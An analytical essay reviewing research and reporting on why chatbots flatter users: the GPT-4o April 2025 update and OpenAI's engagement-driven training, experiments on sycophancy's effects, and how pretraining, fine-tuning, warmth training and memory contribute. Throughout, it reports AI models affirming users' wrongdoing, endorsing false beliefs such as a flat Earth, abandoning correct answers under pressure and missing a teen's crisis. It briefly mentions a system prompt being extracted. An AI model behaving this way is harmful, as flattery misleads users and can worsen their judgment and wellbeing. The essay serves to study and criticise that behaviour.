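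But current refusals are not especially warm. Li, Wang and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of their refusals, while those released by early 2026 did so in 4% or fewer. Refusals now commonly criticize the request, and even when someone asked about suicide or self-harm, around 40% of refusals described the request as wrong. Refusal training could still make a chatbot gentler in other conversations, but the refusals give little reason to expect that.

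Studies that measure refusal and sycophancy in the same models also suggest that the two can vary separately. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) covers conversations about 38 topics. When the user asked directly for an opinion, Llama 4 Maverick refused in about 30% of conversations, and no other model reached 9%. When the user argued for a position instead, every model's refusal rate dropped to 1% or less, but sycophancy was high. The models were engaging with the user's arguments, so their agreement was not a polite way of refusing. Refusal training could still have made them more agreeable.

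In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) tested whether changing a model's sycophancy also changes how often it refuses requests. They trained three Qwen models on flattering answers, using a technique that limits how much of the flattery a model learns. In the largest model, the technique reduced sycophancy by 62% compared with ordinary training on the same answers. Refusals of directly harmful requests rose by only about 2% in that model and fell in the smallest one.

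The two behaviors were more closely connected when users pressed the models to comply. Ordinary training on flattering answers made the models less likely to refuse under that pressure, and limiting the flattery restored some of the lost refusals. So a tendency to flatter may make a chatbot less likely to refuse. The filter theory proposes the reverse effect, that refusal training makes a chatbot flatter more, which Wang and colleagues didn't test directly because they didn't vary the amount of refusal training.

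### The missing experiment

A direct test would start with two copies of the same base model, both trained on the same helpfulness data. Researchers would then train one copy on refusal data and the other on an equal amount of neutral material, because otherwise any difference might come from the extra training alone. Neither copy would have a content filter or a system prompt. Researchers would ask both the same harmless questions, including some with mistakes like the candle seller's, and count compliments, false confirmations, vague answers and refusals separately.

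Counting evasive and flattering answers separately matters because some definitions of sycophancy include evasiveness. *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to delusional or distressed users, treats hedging in place of clear guidance as one of three forms of sycophancy. By that definition, refusal training that only made a chatbot vaguer would appear to make it more sycophantic.

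Counting how often a model changes its answer can also be misleading, because the model may have been swayed by the user's claim or may have been unsure to begin with. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) examines 13 models, some before and some after post-training, and finds that post-training changes a model's certainty far more than it changes the influence of the user's claim. If refusal training made a chatbot less sure of its answers, it would back down more often even if it had not learned to please users.

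Nobody appears to have published the full experiment. Tanwar and Atanasova came close, but they used reward models rather than finished assistants. OpenAI's matched pair are finished assistants, but both had safety training, and Yuan and colleagues report no sycophancy scores for them. Comparing a strict company's models with a permissive company's wouldn't settle the matter, because the models differ in many other ways. Refusal training could cause flattery, but there is no direct evidence that it does.

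### Did newer models lose their empathy?

Some users who protested the loss of GPT-4o blamed safety measures for making its successors colder. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested whether newer models were less empathetic. They wrote 14 emotionally difficult conversations, each with ten user messages, and ran every conversation five times with each of three OpenAI models. A language model scored the 2,100 answers from 1 to 10 on several measures.

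| Measure | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 | 0.115 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 | 0.001 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 | below 0.001 |

The newer models' average empathy scores were slightly higher, but the differences were not statistically significant, meaning that differences at least this large could plausibly occur by chance if the models were really the same. The newer models were clearly better at noticing a crisis. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's average score for crisis detection fell to 3.6 early on, while GPT-5-mini's never dropped below 7.8.

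The advice-safety metric assesses whether a model avoids harmful advice and leaves professional matters to professionals. The newer models did worse on it because they were more willing to give advice. We would expect the opposite if added safeguards had made them more evasive. Keeman and Keeman suggest that users may have seen GPT-4o's tendency to refer them to a doctor as a sign of care.

The study has serious weaknesses. Keeman and Keeman collected no human ratings to check the scores against. The scoring tool, EmpathyC, belongs to a company the first author founded. The two newer models were small, whereas many protesters were comparing GPT-4o with the full GPT-5. The researchers also instructed every model to be warm, which could have hidden differences in their usual tone. They used OpenAI's programming interface, so they couldn't test the automatic switching between models that ChatGPT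 users had complained about.

A nonsignificant difference also doesn't prove that the models were equally empathetic, especially with averages so close to the top of the scale. Replies also score higher on empathy if they validate the user's feelings, so the score doesn't separate sympathy from flattery. Users may have noticed a real change in style that the score didn't capture. But GPT-4o, the model they mourned, was the most cautious of the three about giving advice, so greater caution about advice can't explain why its successors seemed cold.

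## Did companies make chatbots agreeable to keep people using them?

Another explanation for GPT-4o's warmth is that OpenAI made the model agreeable because people come back to a chatbot that praises them. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum about the April 2025 update, a user complained that ChatGPT called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine. The user called this "manipulation," not "refinement." The tech writer Zvi Mowshowitz accused OpenAI of "optimizing for engagement," according to Semafor's *ChatGPT's latest model 'noticeably more sycophantic'* (2025).

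This explanation combines four claims that need different evidence. Most of the evidence from inside companies is about OpenAI, so the last column applies only to OpenAI.

| Claim | What would show it | Status for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The company intended flattery | A plan or instruction to flatter | Alleged; OpenAI denies trying to hold people's attention, and its rules forbid flattery |
| It optimized measures that reward flattery | Training or launch decisions based on users' approval or return visits | Documented |
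| It noticed the flattery and released the model anyway | Warnings before the launch | Documented, but OpenAI and its employees differ on how clear the warnings were |
| It profits from flattery | More use or more subscriptions because of it | Employees report higher use; nobody has shown how much flattery contributed |

The second claim can be true without the first. A company that keeps whichever version of its chatbot brings more people back can end up with one that flatters users, even if nobody there wanted that.

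### How the April 2025 update reached users

OpenAI tests many small changes to a model's training separately, then combines them into one update and tests that. It says the April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, and that each had looked beneficial by itself. One was the new reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company still considers the clicks useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but it concedes they can favor agreeable answers.

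In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published three days before that account, OpenAI described an attempt to make ChatGPT's default personality feel more intuitive and admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback." The post doesn't mention a new signal, but the two accounts are consistent if the clicks were the short-term feedback, because a click records how someone felt about one answer when they read it.

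Before the launch, OpenAI ran several kinds of checks:

- Offline tests of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness mostly looked good.
- Safety tests dealt mainly with malicious users and with high-stakes subjects such as suicide. No test in the launch process tracked sycophancy.
- In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares the results, people seemed to like it.
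- Expert testers, who chat with a model to get a sense of its behavior, had doubts. Some said it "felt" slightly off.

The A/B test was badly suited to catching the problem. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks among the things it measures in such tests, and it had just trained the model to earn thumbs-up clicks, so a flattering model would tend to pass.

OpenAI admits that it released the update despite the testers' doubts. It gave more weight to the users' approval, and later called this "the wrong call."

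*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke anonymously. OpenAI had narrowed many candidate versions down to a handful, and the one that did best in A/B testing was called HH internally. Four employees said that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. But Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

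According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, because some testers were more worried about tone and style. The company may not count a Slack discussion as part of testing. But if the employees are right, OpenAI knew what was wrong with HH, not just that something felt off.

The flattery was obvious within days. One user jokingly pitched a cafe serving soggy cereal, and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential." By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided the update was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt late that night and on Monday began restoring an earlier model, which took about 24 hours.

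The restored version, GG, dated from late March, and OpenAI told the public that its behavior was more balanced. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because reverting to an older version would have lost gains in math, science and coding. This is strong evidence for the third claim, because the company kept offering a model after its chief executive had publicly described the problem. But the reported motive was to keep the model's abilities, not its flattery.

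### The instruction to match the user's vibe

People who believe that OpenAI intended the flattery often cite GPT-4o's system prompt. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked the model into revealing its instructions before and after the fix, according to Fortune (2025). *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) presents both versions. The earlier one included "Try to match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking." The replacement contained instructions to engage "warmly yet honestly" and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery."

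The first line is an instruction to imitate, not to praise, so a chatbot following it would sound gloomy with someone who was gloomy about their candle shop. Willison notes in an update to the post that OpenAI later said the phrase hadn't caused the problem. Other observers reported that it had been in the prompt for much longer. If so, it can't by itself explain why ChatGPT changed in late April. It could still have made things worse, because a model newly trained to win approval might follow such an instruction differently from its predecessor.

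OpenAI could change the prompt overnight, without training anything. But in every conversation, the new instruction had to counteract whatever the model had learned from users' clicks. A model also can't determine from a general rule against flattery which business plans deserve praise.

OpenAI could have separated the two causes by running both the old and new models with each of the old and new prompts. If the new model had flattered people under both prompts and the old model under neither, training would be the cause. OpenAI reported no such comparison in either of its accounts.

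OpenAI's written rules are evidence that it did not make its chatbot agreeable on purpose. As Fortune pointed out, the Model Spec already said the assistant should not flatter users or always agree with them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune it was concerning that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted. He thinks OpenAI failed to control its model, while the forum user thinks the model behaved as OpenAI intended.

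A company can publish one rule and reward something else, so the Model Spec doesn't prove what OpenAI wanted. But given the Spec, anyone who claims OpenAI intended its chatbots to flatter people needs evidence from inside the company.

### What OpenAI measured

The best evidence of that kind is what OpenAI measured. In early 2023 it hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, now the head of ChatGPT, told The New York Times that this was controversial because researchers had cared about impressive demonstrations rather than usage. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

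OpenAI was also training on users' preferences before it added the thumbs signal. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal report (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), describes a shift from evaluations by professionals toward user feedback. One person who worked on the model said the resulting increase in daily users was "like a 'wow' bump."

*As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reproduces more of the Journal's report. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day and recorded which they preferred. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a distillation of those choices, a method employees called LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization." Early versions trained heavily this way improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena (formerly Chatbot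 Arena), the voting site where preferred answers leaned toward agreement.

Some employees warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe. One person described the method as training a model to share users' preferences, and said "you can stick it into your algorithm and max out." This informal description is fair, because optimization can turn a small preference into a habit.

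OpenAI trained on users' approval, tested for it, and paid attention to how often people came back. OpenAI's own accounts describe the training and testing. Its interest in return visits appears in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), a post that people often cite as a denial. There, OpenAI says that its goal isn't to hold people's attention and that it doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks. It says it cares more about whether people leave having done what they came to do. But it also says it pays attention to whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful.

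That denies the use of one engagement measure, time spent, but confirms the use of another, return rate. The difference matters because someone who gets the candle-shop sum right in a minute and comes back next week with a tax question has spent little time and been well served. But someone may also come back because the chatbot called them a genius, and a return rate counts both visits the same way.

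OpenAI had some reason to doubt that frequent use was a sign of success. It worked with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to analyze survey responses from more than 4,000 users and run a monthlong study of 981 people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that heavy use harmed anyone, since lonely people may use chatbots more, but it does make daily visits a poor measure of whether ChatGPT is good for people.

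The company kept using these measures after the April update. In October 2025, Turley told employees that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the newer, safer ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to the message set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year, according to four employees. In early December, after Google's Gemini 3 had passed OpenAI on LM Arena, Altman called for "better use of user signals" and said that OpenAI should top such rankings.

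By then everyone at OpenAI almost certainly knew about the risk. According to the text that Low reposted, Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects, and OpenAI said it had adjusted its training so that user feedback could not have too much influence. A spokeswoman said the company balances this feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing. These safeguards may work, but outsiders can't check how much weight the company gives each signal.

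### Parakhin's account and the lawsuits

Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, comes closer to describing a deliberate choice. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a sycophant because users couldn't handle the truth about themselves*, Parakhin wrote on X that ChatGPT's memory feature was originally meant to let people see and edit the AI's profiles of them. He said people took offense at descriptions such as "has narcissistic tendencies," so the profiles had to be hidden. "Hence this batch of the extreme sycophancy RLHF," he wrote. He added that his own profile had upset him badly when his team showed it to him.

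If Parakhin's account is right, somebody deliberately trained a model to be gentler. But he worked at Microsoft and writes about "my team", so it isn't clear that he had direct knowledge of OpenAI's decisions, and his posts don't include documents or dates. It also isn't clear why anyone needed to train the model to flatter people in ordinary conversation, since hiding the profiles would have solved the problem with them. His account is better evidence of how people react to criticism from a chatbot than of why GPT-4o changed in April 2025.

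In early 2026, a California judge consolidated 13 cases against OpenAI involving ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else. A Wall Street Journal article republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima reports that victims' lawyers and support groups accuse OpenAI of putting engagement and long conversations ahead of safety. Jay Edelson, who represents some of the plaintiffs, said the company knew its chatbot "was killing people."

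These are allegations. Courts consolidate cases to handle them together, without deciding whether the claims are true. OpenAI called the situations heartbreaking and said that it keeps improving how ChatGPT recognizes distress. The company and others also say it is unclear how far chatbots cause such crises, and whether the people affected would have become ill anyway. A plaintiff could win without proving that anyone intended ChatGPT to flatter users, for example if a court found that OpenAI had ignored a known danger. The lawsuits could still help settle the question of intent if they reveal internal messages about the HH decision.

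### Do people come back to a chatbot that takes their side?

The business explanation depends on whether flattery attracts people. The best test of this is the 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, which measured how often chatbots take the user's side and, separately, how this affects people.

For the first part, the researchers gave 11,587 prompts to 11 models. Four were commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and seven were models from Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral whose weights anyone can download. The researchers then used another language model to judge whether each reply explicitly approved of what the user had done or planned to do.

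| Prompts | Number | How often people approved | How often models approved, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | About 87% |
| Reddit posts whose writer the community had judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements about harmful or dishonest acts | 6,560 | Not given | 47% |

Cheng and colleagues report that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This gap seems to be in percentage points, because the study's charts label each model with its difference from the human rate. The table's figure of 87% for advice is based on that reading. The phrase is easy to misread as a relative increase, which would raise a human approval rate of 39% to only 58%.

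The percentages also leave out replies that took no clear position. For the typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 advice replies and 1,432 of the 6,560 replies about harmful acts explicitly approved or disapproved. The 47% approval rate for harmful acts therefore means that the model explicitly approved of about one in ten of all the harmful statements, not nearly half. That is still alarming when the statement is about pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

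The second part consisted of three experiments with 2,405 Americans, who were randomly assigned a chatbot that either took their side or disapproved of what they had done. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts, on the side that Reddit users had judged to be wrong. They read a single reply from the chatbot and wrote a message to the other person in the conflict. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Afterwards, participants rated on seven-point scales how right they had been and how willing they were to apologize, improve the situation or change their behavior. The table shows the difference a sycophantic reply made to these ratings.

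| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, reply presented as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

The effects were smallest in the live chat, which most resembles ordinary use, but they were still clear. In an exploratory analysis of the messages, 75% of participants who had read a disapproving reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one.

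Neither a warm tone nor being told that a human had written the reply significantly changed how right people felt or how willing they were to make up with the other person. So if a company removed the compliments but its chatbot still agreed with people, the harm would probably remain.

People nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the tone experiment and the live chat, they reported trusting the chatbot 6% to 9% more and were 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. Many described it as "objective," "fair" or "honest" when it was only repeating their own view.

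The experiments had no neutral chatbot because participants tended to read neutral replies as quiet approval. The researchers instead compared a chatbot that sided with the user to one that told the user off, so part of the 13% may reflect a dislike of being told off. They also measured what participants said they would do, not whether participants came back a week later or paid for a subscription.

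### How an incentive works without a plan

Suppose a company tests two versions of a chatbot on 100,000 people each. The first corrects the candle seller's sum, and the second congratulates the seller. The next day, 40,000 people return to the first version and 42,000 to the second. The company releases the second because more people came back, and the managers who decide may not have read any of the answers. If the company repeats this with every update, the chatbot can grow more flattering each time without anyone asking for flattery.

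This is close to what employees say happened with HH, except that Model Behavior did read the answers and objected. That objection makes it harder to call the result an accident. A company that chooses a version for its return rate after staff have said it flatters people may not want the flattery, but it is accepting it for the sake of growth.

The experiments by Cheng and colleagues show that users reward sycophancy, which gives companies an incentive to make chatbots agreeable. The researchers also argue that developers have little reason to reduce sycophancy, so market forces alone are unlikely to fix it and regulators should require behavioral audits before release. The experiments didn't study companies, so they didn't test that claim about developers and can't show how any company responded to the incentive.

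It is harder to say whether OpenAI has made money from flattery. According to people quoted in the To Vima article, the company internally credited GPT-4o with big jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025. But GPT-4o also handled text, sound and images, and its updates improved other abilities. More use doesn't always mean more profit either, since OpenAI pays for the computing power behind every answer and many users pay nothing. The closest link to revenue came in August 2025, when OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers after users protested, so loyal users had to pay at least $20 a month to keep it. By January 2026, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chatted with it each day.

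### What flattery costs a company

Cheng and colleagues underrate the reasons a company has to avoid flattery. The April update embarrassed OpenAI within two days and forced it to apologize publicly. People baited the model for fun. When one user asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and "most morally correct people ever to live," ChatGPT answered that they might be closer to that than they realized.

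The people in the A/B test had liked the same model, possibly because each tester saw only their own answers. After the release, people could compare screenshots, and a compliment seems less sincere once you learn that the model also praised a soggy cereal cafe. This would also explain why participants in the experiments trusted the sycophantic chatbot, since none of them saw it agree with the other person in the conflict.

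The complaints came from the most vocal users, so we can't infer from them what most users thought. But they show that approval of single answers can be a poor predictor of what people think of a product after a week.

Professional use should also discourage flattery. Someone who asks a chatbot to check a contract can lose money if it approves a bad clause, and a business can compare results across many employees. OpenAI makes a similar argument about all its customers, writing that people who get real help will "decide to subscribe for the long haul." The Journal reported that Anthropic had edged ahead of OpenAI among corporate clients in late 2025. Nothing in the report suggests that this was because Claude flattered them less, but Anthropic's lead shows that a company can compete for customers who need accuracy more than praise.

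These costs have changed what OpenAI does, though not always in the same direction. It described GPT-5 as "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o, then brought GPT-4o back when users protested. When OpenAI eventually retired GPT-4o, it said that few people still used the model. People briefed on the decision said that OpenAI had also found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain. OpenAI seems to have cared about both engagement and honesty, since it released GPT-5 in a less agreeable form but worried that the new model failed to connect with users.

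### What companies now promise and measure

After the April update, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat behavior and personality problems as reasons to stop a release, even when A/B tests look good. If OpenAI had followed that rule in April, the testers' doubts could have blocked HH. But the promise doesn't include a score that a model must reach, so outsiders can't tell whether a particular release met it.

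Anthropic had a test for sycophancy as early as 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. It has since published figures from real conversations, which Willison quoted in May 2026. An automatic classifier examined conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. It checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly.

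| Conversations | Share with sycophantic behavior |
|---|---|
| All requests for personal guidance | 9% |
| About relationships | 25% |
| About spirituality | 38% |

Claude can rarely check what users say about the two subjects with high rates. In a conversation about a quarrel, it has only one side's account. The classifier has only that account too, so it may miss cases in which Claude accepted an unfair description of the other person.

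The 9% isn't directly comparable to the 51% that Cheng and colleagues found for Reddit posts, so the two figures don't show that Claude is far less sycophantic than other models. The researchers picked posts whose writers were in the wrong, while many of the people who ask Claude for guidance are presumably in the right. Anthropic also used its own classifier to count several behaviors, while the *Science* study counted only explicit approval. Comparing companies would require running the same test on current models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

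OpenAI has also begun to let customers choose personalities such as "candid" or "friendly" and adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. This may satisfy people who miss GPT-4o without making ChatGPT effusive with everyone else. In the experiments, a friendly tone did little to change people's judgment, but agreement changed it a great deal. A warmth setting is therefore fairly harmless if it changes only the tone, but risky if it also makes the chatbot stop correcting people.

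Evasiveness can also be a deliberate product decision. In its August 2025 post about what it optimizes ChatGPT for, OpenAI wrote that when someone asks, "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", ChatGPT should ask questions and help the person weigh the pros and cons rather than give an answer. The company said it would soon introduce this behavior for other high-stakes personal decisions. A user who wanted a verdict might find the reply evasive and blame a filter, or suspect that the questions are meant to prolong the conversation. OpenAI's stated reason is that ChatGPT should guide people through personal challenges without deciding for them.

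## How much comes from pretraining, personality, memory and the user?

Some Reddit users attributed chatbots' flattery to causes other than companies' training decisions. They thought that chatbots copy the people-pleasing they find on the internet, mirror whoever is using them, or have picked up flattery from everyone's conversations. Researchers have now tested parts of each explanation.

The starting model matters because reward training, as Shapira and colleagues showed, multiplies the odds of answers the model already gives. An answer the starting model never gives keeps a probability of zero, whatever reward it would earn. So if most of the flattery is in place before any rater compares two answers, correcting the raters' preferences would stop it from growing but leave what was already there.

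### Do base models already agree with people?

In 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic gave models short biographies in which a user stated an opinion, then asked a question about it with two possible answers. Larger models took the user's side more often. Models did this even without RLHF, which neither added to the tendency nor removed it. This fits the idea that models learn to please from human writing. But *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* recounts a 2023 rerun of one of the tests, in which OpenAI's base models showed little or no sign of this. Only some models that OpenAI had trained further clearly took the user's side.

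*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) compared Google's PaLM with Flan-PaLM, a version given instruction tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning on examples of instructions and good responses. Agreement with the user's opinion grew with model size in both, and instruction tuning increased it further. When the prompt left out the user's opinion, the models didn't favor the answers that would have matched it, so the opinion was causing the agreement.

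Sharma and colleagues found that the effect of RLHF depends on which behavior is measured. As a model from the 2022 study went through reinforcement learning, it became more likely to adjust its feedback and its factual answers to please the user, two behaviors the opinion test doesn't measure. But they saw no clear trend in how often it repeated a user's factual mistake, such as crediting a poem to the wrong poet.

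Those models are long out of date. Yang and colleagues ran the opinion test and two others on SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, including their base models. Higher scores mean more sycophancy, and 50% is neutral on the opinion test.

| Test | Model | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the user's side on an opinion | SmolLM3 | 71% | 92% | 92% |
| | OLMo 3 | 72% | 80% | 94% |
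| | Tülu 3 | 72% | 85% | 94% |
| Protects the user's self-image when giving advice | SmolLM3 | 41% | 77% | 75% |
| | OLMo 3 | 53% | 84% | 87% |
| | Tülu 3 | 48% | 75% | 74% |
| Drops a right answer when the user disputes it | SmolLM3 | 66% | 53% | 43% |
| | OLMo 3 | 78% | 61% | 68% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59% | 51% | 46% |

The base models already leaned toward the user's opinions, and later training roughly doubled that lean or more. OLMo 3's largest increase, almost 12 points, came in a final stage of training. That stage rewards answers a program can check, such as solutions to math problems, so raters' preferences can't directly explain the increase.

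The advice scores combine emotional validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing of the problem. They rose by 27 to 35 points between the base model and the end of supervised fine-tuning. The base models already accepted the user's framing, but validation and indirectness rose sharply during supervised fine-tuning in all three model families. Indirectness is the closest of these measures to evasiveness, so a chatbot can learn from sample answers to avoid giving direct advice, before any preference training. Refusal training may still contribute, because sample answers can include refusals and cautious replies.

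*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* reports nearly the opposite of the last test, which seems to show that base models are the worst at standing by a right answer. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions and then replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three base models they could measure mostly kept their answers. The finished assistants dropped more than half of the right answers they had held least firmly, and some dropped many that they had held firmly.

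The two studies applied different kinds of pressure. Yang and colleagues used rebuttals that escalated to include reasons and citations, and asked for written answers, which base models often garble. The other study used a bare objection and counted only replies that still gave a letter. A base model may change its answer in response to an argument because the argument looks like evidence, but not in response to a plain "are you sure?" Backing down at a plain objection seems more like a behavior learned in assistant training. In Tülu 3, it was most common right after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training reduced it.

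Even when base models follow a claim in the prompt, they may be predicting text rather than trying to please anyone. A sentence that merely mentioned an option, "One of the listed options is B," moved the models at least half as far toward B as a professor's endorsement did. Base models also gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. Both results fit this explanation, since answers mentioned in a document are often right, especially when an expert gives them.

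The poster who blamed human writing was therefore partly right. Pretraining makes a model lean toward whatever the prompt suggests, but much of the validation that people recognize as flattery appears when developers train it to be an assistant. No study cited here trained a model on less people-pleasing text to see whether the lean disappeared.

Yang and colleagues also looked for flattery in the training data. The models saw between 7 and 43 times as many examples in supervised fine-tuning as in preference training, and the four datasets that leaned most toward agreement all came from supervised fine-tuning. Datasets about personas tended to score high for agreement, as did text with cheerful words such as "glad" and "pleased." These correlations don't prove that the datasets made the models flatter people, but they raise the possibility that giving a model a cheerful personality also makes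 it more likely to agree.

### Does a warm personality make a chatbot less accurate?

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this directly in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, the *Nature* version of the warmth study mentioned earlier. They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations to be warmer while keeping the content the same. They fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies, then compared each model with its original on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

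In one example, a user says that they feel down and that they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the user, but the warm model offers sympathy and replies, "You're right, the Earth is flat!"

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration for the chatbot | 5.2 |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
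| The question and a wrong belief | 11 |
| The question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The effect on ordinary questions averaged 7.4 points, but the paper's summary makes it sound larger by giving a range of 10 to 30 points. A 7.4-point change is still large for models whose original error rates ranged from 4% to 35%.

Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better. Warm replies were shorter, but controlling for length reduced the effect of warmth only from 7.4 points to 7.0. On standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, the warm models matched the originals, except for the smallest model on one test. The warm models were more sycophantic but refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, which is further evidence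 that sycophancy and refusals can have separate causes.

The main uncertainty is what the models learned. The researchers counted validating language as part of warmth, along with empathy and an informal tone. A model that learns to validate people's feelings may start validating their factual claims too. A friendly tone without the validation might do less harm. The researchers checked a sample of 50 rewritten replies against the originals, but they could have missed small changes in emphasis in the others. Companies may train for warmth more carefully, for example by including replies that disagree kindly.

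A warmth setting in a commercial chatbot may affect accuracy as well as tone, since training a model to sound friendly can also make it more likely to produce false statements.

### What do memory and past conversations add?

If a chatbot simply mirrored its users, it should have no particular tendency to agree with someone it knows nothing about. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested how chatbots respond when they do know something about the user. For two weeks, 38 American students asked a chatbot running on GPT 4.1 Mini the questions they would normally ask one, sending an average of 90 messages each.

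The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the writer in the wrong. Each model answered with no background, with a student's whole conversation history, or with a short memory profile based on that history. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the user had done something wrong.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without background | Change with the student's conversations | Change with a memory profile |
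|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The first column is evidence against the mirror theory, since the models often sided with users they had no information about. The profiles made three models much worse, but perhaps not because of the personal details. How accurately a model could guess a student's personality made no significant difference. Each profile also came with an instruction to personalize the answer, and the researchers suspect that such instructions matter more than the personal details. Testing this would require giving the models the same profile without the instruction.

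Even conversations generated by ChatGPT that contained nothing about the student raised the rate by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. The study compared answers with and without two weeks of history, so it didn't measure whether agreement grows as a conversation continues. Penn State's news article, *AI-powered chatbots can become too agreeable over time, researchers report*, suggests that it does.

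The researchers built their own memory profiles because companies don't let outsiders test their memory features. Those features may choose details more carefully or include more of them. The sample was also small. The user was in the wrong in every dilemma, so the study can't show whether memory made the models agree more with people who were right.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a larger test with invented users. They wrote 3,298 messages, each with a claim that needed some correction or caution, and gave 14 models the messages along with different kinds of background. The changes below are averages across the models.

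| Background given to the model | Change in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A one-paragraph profile of the user, just before the message | +7.0 |
| The same profile, followed by a long conversation with that user | +3.5 |
| The same profile, followed by a long series of science and coding questions | +2.4 |
| Personal conversation without a profile | +1.7 to +2.6 |
| Science and coding questions alone | −1.5 |

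A profile of somebody else had little effect on agreement, so it mattered that the profile described the user. But a personal conversation increased agreement even when it came from a different user. Perhaps any personal conversation makes a model more likely to give a friendly reply, while a run of science questions makes it more likely to give a correct one, though the study doesn't test this.

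The two studies disagree about whether background of any kind makes a chatbot more agreeable. They tested different models and used different filler, since the ChatGPT-generated conversations included writing help as well as factual questions. The effect of a profile is also much smaller in the second study, perhaps partly because Jain and colleagues asked only about people who had behaved badly, limited each answer to 75 words and told the models to personalize. I trust the direction of the profile effect more than either estimate of its size.

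The same user profiles increased inappropriate agreement by 21.4 points in GPT-4o Mini but by only 0.3 in Claude 4.6 Opus. This difference suggests that users don't cause flattery by themselves, and that the effect of what they reveal depends on the model's training.

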